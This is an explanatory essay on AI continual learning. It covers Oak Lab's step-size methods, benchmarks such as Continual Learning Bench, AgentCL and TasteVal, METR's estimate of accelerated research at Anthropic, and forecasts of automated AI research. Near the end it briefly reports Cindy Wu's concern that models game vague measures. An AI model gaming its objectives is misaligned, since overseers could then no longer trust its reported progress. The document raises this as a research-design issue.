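Developers may not need a new kind of network to deal with plasticity loss. The Zyphra models lost plasticity despite the usual penalty on large weights, but Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that a stronger penalty during pretraining made models gain more from later training. Resetting every weight is a poor solution because it also erases what the model knows. In *FIRE* (2026), fully reset language models did worse than models that had already lost plasticity.

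### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered Sutton in October 2025 with a post called "Animals vs Ghosts", which MarketNews reprinted. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so it can't have learned to run from its own experience. Most of that ability came from evolution. AI developers can't repeat evolution, but they can pretrain a model on internet documents so that it doesn't start from nothing. Karpathy wrote, "Pretraining is our crappy evolution". Developers can then train the model further with RL. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy called the resulting models ghosts because they imitate people and did not evolve, but he thought developers should make them more like animals over time.

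Patel objected, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, that evolution supplied a way to find knowledge, not the knowledge itself. He pointed out that evolution had to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up more than 300 times as much space. Karpathy agreed that DNA must contain learning algorithms, but said the aim was to build something useful, not an animal.

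Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel another reason to doubt the comparison with evolution, which Amodei also uses. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever granted that evolution may have prepared people to see and move. But he said people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. Double-entry bookkeeping, which is only some centuries old, is also too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it.

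Sutskever imagined releasing a system like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows few jobs but can learn any of them. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error at work. The system would still be trained before release, but to learn fast rather than to do particular jobs. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and declined to explain how he would build it.

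Even if an agent learned quickly, its first employers, such as the building firm's owner, would have to put up with a beginner's mistakes. Sutton's plan to copy experienced agents would spare later customers most of these. But he warned Patel that absorbing what its copies have learned could corrupt an agent, so sharing lessons may be harder than copying files.

Language models have done better than Sutton's account suggests they would. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became attached to it. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries. By that autumn, language models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Silver and Sutton's leading example, DeepMind's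 AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million of its own.

Sutton can reply that mathematics is a special case. He had already told Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. A proof checker also provides a clear standard of right and wrong, which he thinks conversation lacks. The discoveries refute his general claim about generative AI, but they don't show that a model with fixed weights can learn one firm's business.

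### What Oak Lab has built so far

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Besides continual backpropagation, his cure gives every weight its own step size, which sets how far one example can move it. In the simplest case,

change in weight i = αᵢ × error × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input to that weight and αᵢ is its step size. IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992, raises αᵢ when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. If large invoices are regularly paid late, the weight for invoice size stays easy to change. If the day of the week makes no difference, its weight soon hardly moves. Most weights in a large network would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would leave them nearly untouched.

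In its first research post, Oak Lab tested a version for neural networks, called NetworkIDBD. The Next Web reports that it learned the real pattern in noisy data, while the standard training method also learned the noise. That result is useful, but it doesn't address the difficulty of learning from the owner's single remark about van repairs, because an algorithm that recognizes what matters by seeing it repeatedly has little evidence to learn from when something happens once.

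Javed doesn't think developers can add these methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. Oak Lab would have to train a new model from scratch, and he expects results to get worse before they get better. He told Sequoia Capital that, for now, learning from one example at a time with ordinary methods destroys earlier knowledge, which is why Cursor has to combine data from many users.

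Continual learning is also only part of the design. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that invents its own abstractions, sets itself subtasks based on them, and plans with what it learns. According to the blogger galtay's notes on a 2025 talk, Sutton said that some steps would be finished if continual deep learning worked, while for another there were "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

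The energy target is further off. Javed concedes that just storing a trillion weights in today's memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a 2,000-watt version today would be enough, but Oak Lab has not shown one.

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the company's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. This would save computing, but it rules out retraining on old examples, the simplest protection against forgetting. Oak Lab has not yet published results from an agent that does office work, or from a language model trained with its methods. A first real test could be to have a small model learn from a single stream of work for a year, then check whether it still learns as quickly as it did at the start and still remembers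 what it knew then.

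## Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL: measuring improvement with experience

To test whether an agent learns on the job, an evaluator has to follow it through a series of related tasks. Most benchmarks reset the model before each task, so they measure ability but not improvement. Suppose one bookkeeping agent scores 80 at the start of a sequence and 81 at the end, while another goes from 60 to 75. An ordinary benchmark would put the first agent 20 points ahead, and that agent is the better choice for an owner who needs help for one afternoon. But if each kept improving at its own rate, the second would overtake the first partway through the next sequence.

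A rising score doesn't prove that an agent has learned, because the later tasks may be easier. Researchers can check by giving the same tasks to a copy of the agent that starts each one with no memory of the others. The gain from experience is the difference between the agent's score and the copy's. If both scores rise from 60 to 75, experience made no difference.

### Six sequences with something to learn

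*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures gain on six sequences of tasks. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover early and use later.

| Sequence | Length | What an agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 questions | Where the data is and in what format |
| Software repairs | 19 bugs | How two projects organize and test their code |
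| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Patient survival | 20 datasets | How traits affect survival of an invented disease |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | How demand grows for each product and city |

The database holds Amazon product reviews under column names that the researchers obscured. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent may run up to 15 queries per question, and a correct answer scores more if it took fewer queries. After question 20, the researchers rename a table and change some formats, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

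No developer could have taught a model these facts before release, so training coverage cannot help on this benchmark. Training can still make a model faster at working the facts out, as the argument for generalization predicts.

Asawa and colleagues express gain as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

For example, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 on the database questions with memory and 0.205 without it. The maximum score is 1, so it gained 0.346 of a possible 0.795, or about 44%. If the two bookkeeping agents improve steadily and the maximum is 100, their gains are 2.5% and about 19%.

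### Full history or notes

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory. The simplest memory keeps the whole history in the context window. A notepad lets the model write and revise its own notes. The Mem0 software extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE is the system of playbooks that an agent edits one entry at a time. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and summarize it as it grows. The table gives the average gain across the six sequences for three of the models.

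| Memory | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | not tested |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |

With the full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 16.4%. Opus 4.7 was stronger than Sonnet 4.6 but didn't gain more from experience.

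Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats systems built to manage memory. It beat the notepad for two of the three models, and it beat ACE, which cost more than three times as much to run, but it only tied with Mem0, which cost the same. The result gives Amodei's view some support, since no method did better than a long context. But the longest sequence has 120 tasks, while the building firm gets 200 invoices in a month, and notes help less when the whole history still fits in the context window.

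None of the 12 systems changes its model's weights, so the benchmark can't show whether changing them would help. The earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B tested both notes and weight training on the same tasks, but that model is far weaker than the ones in these systems.

It is also hard to say whether 25% is a lot. To reach the maximum on the database questions, an agent would have to answer all 40, including the first, without running a query. The maximum in poker assumes a player who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand. No learner could do either, so we need to know how much a person would gain on the same tasks. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, is working on human results for some of them. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original 12 systems, with slightly different figures.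 None used a model newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4.

### When experience makes an agent worse

In poker, five of the 12 systems did worse with memory than without it. Sonnet 4.6 won about 3,170 chips over the 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but about 1,150 with its notepad. In the furniture forecasts, the same model with the same kind of notepad had the largest gain of any system, from an average score of 0.36 to 0.84. One possible reason is that the furniture market follows the same rules throughout, while the poker opponent changes four times, so notes about one player may mislead the agent about the next.

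Asawa and colleagues report that agents often cling to an early belief after feedback has shown it is wrong, but also overreact to the latest result. One agent scored 0.945 on its furniture forecasts, decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted that sales would rise from 321 to 580 over five years. Each score covered 75 forecasts, so the agent had little evidence either time that its bed frame forecast was the cause.

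A third agent had the right information and didn't use it. For the fifteenth dataset on the invented disease, it had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which were defined by traits missing from this dataset but included in earlier ones. The agent decided that those groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same estimate. Agents learned least in this sequence of datasets, the only one in which they got no feedback on how well they had done. The lack of feedback may partly explain this, though the datasets were also designed to mislead.

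The researchers split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first task after something changes, when the agent has only old lessons to rely on. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks after that. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, while Claude Code and the systems given full histories had more plasticity. An agent with both a notepad and a full history might do better than an agent with only one of them, but the benchmark didn't include such an agent.

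### AgentCL: how the tasks are related

How much an agent can gain from experience depends on how much its tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a test from Ohio State University, controls this directly in coding, research and language tasks. Its compositional streams are sequences in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while its naive streams are sequences with no guarantee that anything carries over.

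The test measures whether an agent improves as it works through a stream of tasks (plasticity), whether it keeps what it learned when it repeats those tasks (stability), and whether the lessons help with tasks outside the stream (generalization). Shu and colleagues also built a memory system, MemProbe, which stores records of past work, general insights and skills, and discards experiences that seem unreliable.

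Memory designs were hard to tell apart on naive streams, but compositional streams showed much more clearly how well each design picked up new lessons. Gains from memory were often small on naive streams and on tasks outside the stream, and memory sometimes made agents worse. On one set of coding problems, Shu and colleagues report a best accuracy of 66.7% for the compositional stream and 44.5% for the naive one. We can't treat that difference as the value of memory, because the two streams may not be equally hard.

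This means a developer can make a memory system look useless or useful by choosing the stream. It also makes the disagreement between Patel and his critics measurable. Learning on the job matters a lot if the bookkeeper's days resemble a compositional stream, with the same suppliers and odd accounts coming back, but general skill matters more if most of her tasks are mostly unrelated. Nobody has yet sorted a real job's tasks in this way.

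A job also mixes different kinds of work, and a lesson from one can do harm in another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on code repairs. An agent with a separate memory for each kind of repair scored 0.063 higher, on average, than one with a single memory, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with a single memory therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated. The building firm's agent might similarly need to store what it learns about chasing customers separately from what it learns about paying suppliers.

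Agents are also poor at deciding what to write down. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes Continual-ARC, in which small puzzles return after a break in a slightly different form. When three kinds of agent software, all running GPT-6 Luna, chose what notes to keep, the notes saved almost no effort. One loaded its notes nearly every time a puzzle returned, but the notes contained only general advice. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the effort that memory could have saved. Mowshowitz was right that a stored program can hold a skill that prose doesn't, but the researchers had to tell the agents to store one.

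An agent can also forget when its weights stay fixed. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents given more tools, skills or helper agents failed at tasks they had previously solved.

### Newer models learn more from practice

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on newer models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents had 30 minutes for each of a series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use. All five agents found good solutions sooner when they remembered earlier problems. A quarter of the way through, they were 24 points ahead of the copies without memory. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

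This is good evidence for the view that a capable model can do without on-the-job learning, at least when the data contains everything it needs. The copies without memory could work out again what the others remembered, but the building firm's agent couldn't work out something the owner mentioned once on the phone. Even where a fresh agent catches up, memory saves time, which lowers the bill for an owner who pays for computing by the hour.

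The strongest evidence that models can learn from notes comes from a board game. Epoch AI has agents play *Earthborne Rangers* ten times and counts only the better of the last two results, so they can use the earlier games to explore. Notes are their only way to keep specific facts when the software shortens their context. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and that they improve almost as much as people do. Anthropic had seen a similar trend in the card game *Slay the Spire*, where saved files helped Fable 5 three times as much as they helped Opus 4.8.

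Patel argues that models learn too little from notes and need far more practice than people. Ten games is very little practice, and these models kept their weights fixed. The Continual Learning Bench scores, which come from models released by the spring of 2026, may therefore be far below what the newest models could achieve. Still, a game has clear rules and a clear result and can be restarted, while the bookkeeper can't close December ten times and have only the last two attempts count.

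These improvements came with new models, so training before release seems to be making models better at learning after release. Developers could train for this directly. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents become less reliable when nobody resets them between tasks. RL on sequences of tasks made them more reliable, including in settings where they hadn't trained. A bookkeeping environment could likewise cover a whole year at one invented company, so that what the model learns in February helps it in November. This would combine the two routes, since the model would practice learning on the job before release.

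### What the tests leave out

Two tests come closer to employment. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes one with 44 simulated workdays, in which an agent has to follow a workplace's rules as they change through users' feedback. In its main part, the agent answers 10 to 15 questions a day for 30 days and learns after each one how it did, which is more regular feedback than most bookkeepers get. *Continual Learning Exam* sets realistic assignments but acknowledges that measuring how much of the score comes from learning would require running the same agents with their memory reset. Six models succeeded on an average of 28.2% of assignments with one kind of agent software and 16.8% with another. The better software may help models remember, or it may just help them use tools.

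None of these tests follows an agent through months of real work. In most of them the agent has no colleagues to ask why a customer is upset, and nobody comes to trust or distrust it. Goals change only when the designers change them. Feedback is usually immediate and correct, whereas the owner of the building firm may say nothing for weeks, or complain about an entry that was right. Real work also can't be repeated, and *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in a stream of situations that each come up only once.

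### An agent and a new employee in the same job

A more decisive test would follow agents and new employees through the same job for six months. A bookkeeping service could find 60 small firms that each need a bookkeeper and randomly assign the firms to three groups of 20. Each firm in the first group gets a new employee. Each firm in the second gets an agent with fixed weights that keeps notes and full records. Each firm in the third gets the same agent, but its weights are also trained on the firm's work. The employees and agents have the same access to files and can ask the same people questions.

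To measure gain, the researchers would also need newcomers. In the first month and again in the sixth, a fresh copy of the agent would repeat five days of each firm's work on a copy of its books, starting each day with the files but no memory. Five temporary bookkeepers would do the same for the firms with employees. Each would spend one day at every firm, so they would always be newcomers. Each time, their 100 days of work would cost about $19,000 at the median wage. An accountant who didn't know who had done the work would grade all of it.

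With about ten invoices a day, this gives 1,000 invoices for each comparison. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to tell 80% accuracy from 85% if the firms are similar. Phone calls can't be repeated, so the researchers would have to judge them by comparing the groups' results, such as how many customers paid on time and how many were still customers a year later.

| Result in the sixth month | What it would support |
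|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the agent does as well as the employees | Practice before release is enough |
| The agent with notes and records does as well, but a fresh copy doesn't | Amodei's view that learning in context is enough |
| Only the agent with trained weights does as well | Patel's view that notes can't replace learning |
| No agent does as well | Depends on how the fresh copy compares with the temporary bookkeepers |

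In the last case, if a fresh copy did much worse than the temporary bookkeepers, that would show that the agent lacked general ability. If the copy did about as well, the problem would be that the agent hadn't learned enough since it started.

The researchers should also record how much time each owner spends on corrections, because if an agent improves only when its owner teaches it for an hour a day, the owner is still doing part of the job.

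The main difficulty is that developers would release better models before the six months were over. The researchers could have each new model do a few days of the same work with and without the old agent's notes. If the notes no longer made a difference, the new model would have made up for its lack of six months' experience on its first day.

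## Patel's change of mind: automating AI research first

New models keep making up for older models' lack of experience, and people still lead most of the research that produces them. Some forecasters expect AI to take over that research before it takes over most other jobs. If they are right, training environments would have to produce a competent worker in only one occupation, AI research. Many copies of that worker could then work out how to build a model that learns bookkeeping or video editing on the job.

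In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected this plan because he doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability, and because labs were still teaching models to make slides. He expected progress in the opposite order. Models would gradually get better at learning on the job, and copies working across the economy would then pool their lessons in a shared model.

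### Two people who expected research to come first

Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued in June 2025, in a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that AI research would be automated first. He therefore expected AI to learn on the job several years sooner than Patel did. He reasoned that research would speed up once AI could program better than any person, and again once AI did all of the research. A discovery that seemed due in 2032 might then arrive within months.

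Kokotajlo expected the first version of learning on the job to be inelegant. In his scenario *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune a model every week and later every day, using more and more data from real jobs, until a better method takes over in mid-2027. Cursor's shared updates to Composer already resemble the early stages of this process.

Ryan Greenblatt was less sure that drastic change was near, but he also expected AI research to be automated before other work. The environments and computing that make up for inefficient learning are easier to pay for in one very valuable occupation than in 800. He added that if efficient learning needs a lot of computing, even a model capable of it might not improve very quickly.

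### The argument from mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026) explained his change of mind on November 13 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. That would include video editors, so he also expected a good AI editor sooner than he had before.

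AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. This is a strong reply to his own remark about children, because a system can evidently solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades while still learning less from experience than a child does.

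Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than many proofs. A lab mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can find out by running an experiment.

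His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen that attention (comparing queries with keys) could carry information across long texts. A tireless system that had read everything might have combined the existing ideas sooner. But this is easier to say in hindsight, because in 2015 there were many other combinations to try, and each trial took computing power. Training methods are also harder to verify than proofs, which are finished once a checker accepts them, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

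### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Patel's main evidence that this is already happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate.

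| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

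If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, methods have to improve three times as fast:

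½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of discovery ∝ √(work × experimental compute)

and with the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. That agreement is weak support, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

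A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach if AI helps with only part of the job. A researcher who spends half her week writing code can at most double her output, even if the coding takes no time. To work ten times as fast, she has to save time on at least 90% of what she does. Patel cites Anthropic's statement that by August Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. That share is far below 90%, though Claude may also help with much of the work it doesn't lead.

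The result still surprised well-informed people. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The result also bears on Patel's older argument, because a leading lab has plenty of organizational context, including its own code and years of failed experiments. If AI has sped up research there this much, it has been very useful in that workplace despite lacking human-like learning, perhaps because so much of the context is in files that a model can read.

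### Choosing experiments

Writing code faster helps little if a researcher runs the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore tests how well a model chooses experiments separately from how well it writes code. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent implements and runs it, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting text for pretraining, and each allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

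The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, with at least two experts per task. They used the best human attempt at each task for comparison. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

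Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, however much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not accelerated. Models are getting much quicker at reaching a good result, but their best results are improving more slowly.

AI models do seem to be learning from their own experiments for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. But in the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An agent with the same habit at the building firm might change how it writes payment reminders because one customer happened to pay early.

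Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed or combined known recipes, some modified one, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, perhaps because forty hours on one chip isn't enough for an invention, so the result is limited evidence about AI's ability to invent.

The tasks were also unusual in having a fast and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and we don't know how the experts would have done without the score because they always had it. But researchers at a lab usually have to devise their own measure of progress, and the test doesn't include choosing a problem worth solving.

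### Choosing problems

Models do worse when the question itself is open. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements of such work in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

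*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by models with the papers that human researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The proposals often matched the papers' problems and motivations, but matched their concrete approaches much less often. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. This is a concern for plans that rely on a million copies of one AI researcher, since the copies may keep having the same ideas. However, the test scores proposals by their resemblance to human work, so a good idea that people missed would get no credit.

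Hall and Myers (2026) found the reverse in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. The two tests cover different fields and use different standards, so it is hard to say whether models are weaker at choosing questions or at studying them.

Training can't easily fix this while people disagree about what good judgment is. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, choosing cases where experienced researchers tended to agree. It still estimates that another researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A verifier based on such opinions would be far noisier than a proof checker.

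In a discussion Patel hosted in September 2026, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that work gets held up wherever the model has poor judgment or can't check itself. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive. People are amazed by each new model, he said, but after about a month it starts to feel dumb. He could not predict how many more times this would happen.

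Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the resulting models "dramatically different in nature" (Lambert, 2026, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*). If he is right, automated engineering could produce better versions of today's models that still don't learn the way an employee does.

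### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the feedback loop

Whether automated research leads to a sudden jump depends partly on how much AI can improve without more chips. In the strongest version, which researchers call a software-only singularity, better AI uses a fixed stock of computing more efficiently, does better research with it, and so produces still better AI.

Some invented numbers show why people can disagree so much about this. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling makes the AI researchers faster, but also leaves harder problems for the next one. If the first effect is stronger, so that every doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, ten doublings take

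12 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) / 0.25 ≈ 45 months

If the second is stronger and each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, the same ten doublings take about 33 years. Nobody has measured this ratio well. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic's stock of computing was also growing at the time, so its progress does not show what would happen if the stock were fixed.

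Mechanize's co-founder Ege Erdil told Patel on November 27 that the evidence does not justify much confidence in such a loop, and gave it a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years. Patel summarizes Erdil's view as about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. That fits Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation.

Kokotajlo puts the chance before 2029 above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects AI's weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns flexibly from all kinds of experience. He made the same argument in June 2025. The evidence for its first step is now much better, but the evidence for the second, from automated research to flexible learning, has hardly changed.

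Forecasting models are very sensitive to assumptions of this kind. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into one model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI's ability to choose experiments improves as fast at a leading lab as it does on their eight small tasks.

At the September discussion, Patel asked his guests what technical reason might explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. One suggestion was the gap between simulation and reality, and Beren Millidge added that continual learning might prove extremely hard. Charlie O'Neill, who doubts that today's methods can absorb hundreds of small updates, said the answer depends on how far current training methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Automated researchers will have little left to find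 if those methods are already close to that limit. If the methods are far from it, the researchers will have to abandon the approach they were trained to improve.

### Learning on the job as a research problem

Patel still thinks models have the weakness he first pointed out. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a follow-up on AI that builds better AI, he says that models are still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he now expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Models would then become generally capable in the way people are.

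Patel still employs his editors, but in an advertisement on his September podcast he said that his team used an agent called Grok Bot to suggest edits and clips based on a file of his preferences, which saved the editors from sorting through hours of footage. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent works, but the arrangement resembles what Mowshowitz recommended in 2025.

The plan works only if an AI researcher can make measurable progress on learning on the job. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. The transformer, for example, began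 as a better way to translate and turned out to suit images too.

Data is another possible obstacle. Patel paid for a study covering 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. In public datasets, most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text. AI researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so he sees no reason why AI could not do it. But filtering will not find text about one building firm's suppliers. To teach a model about them, the automated researcher would have to invent a way to learn from very little data.

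An automated AI researcher could at least measure its progress. Mastering a new game takes hours, and tests such as Continual Learning Bench score how much an agent gains from experience. The researcher could try thousands of learning methods against such tests. If one worked as well as Patel hopes, the building firm could use that method without anyone building an environment for bookkeeping.

Games give quick, accurate feedback, but the firm's owner often doesn't. A method could win at every game and still learn the wrong lesson from an invoice that the owner approved without reading. Trials at real firms would reveal this, but they would take six months however fast the automated researcher thinks. The researcher would therefore have to do most of its testing on simulated firms with simulated owners, and it would need results from real firms to check whether the simulated owners behaved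 like real ones.
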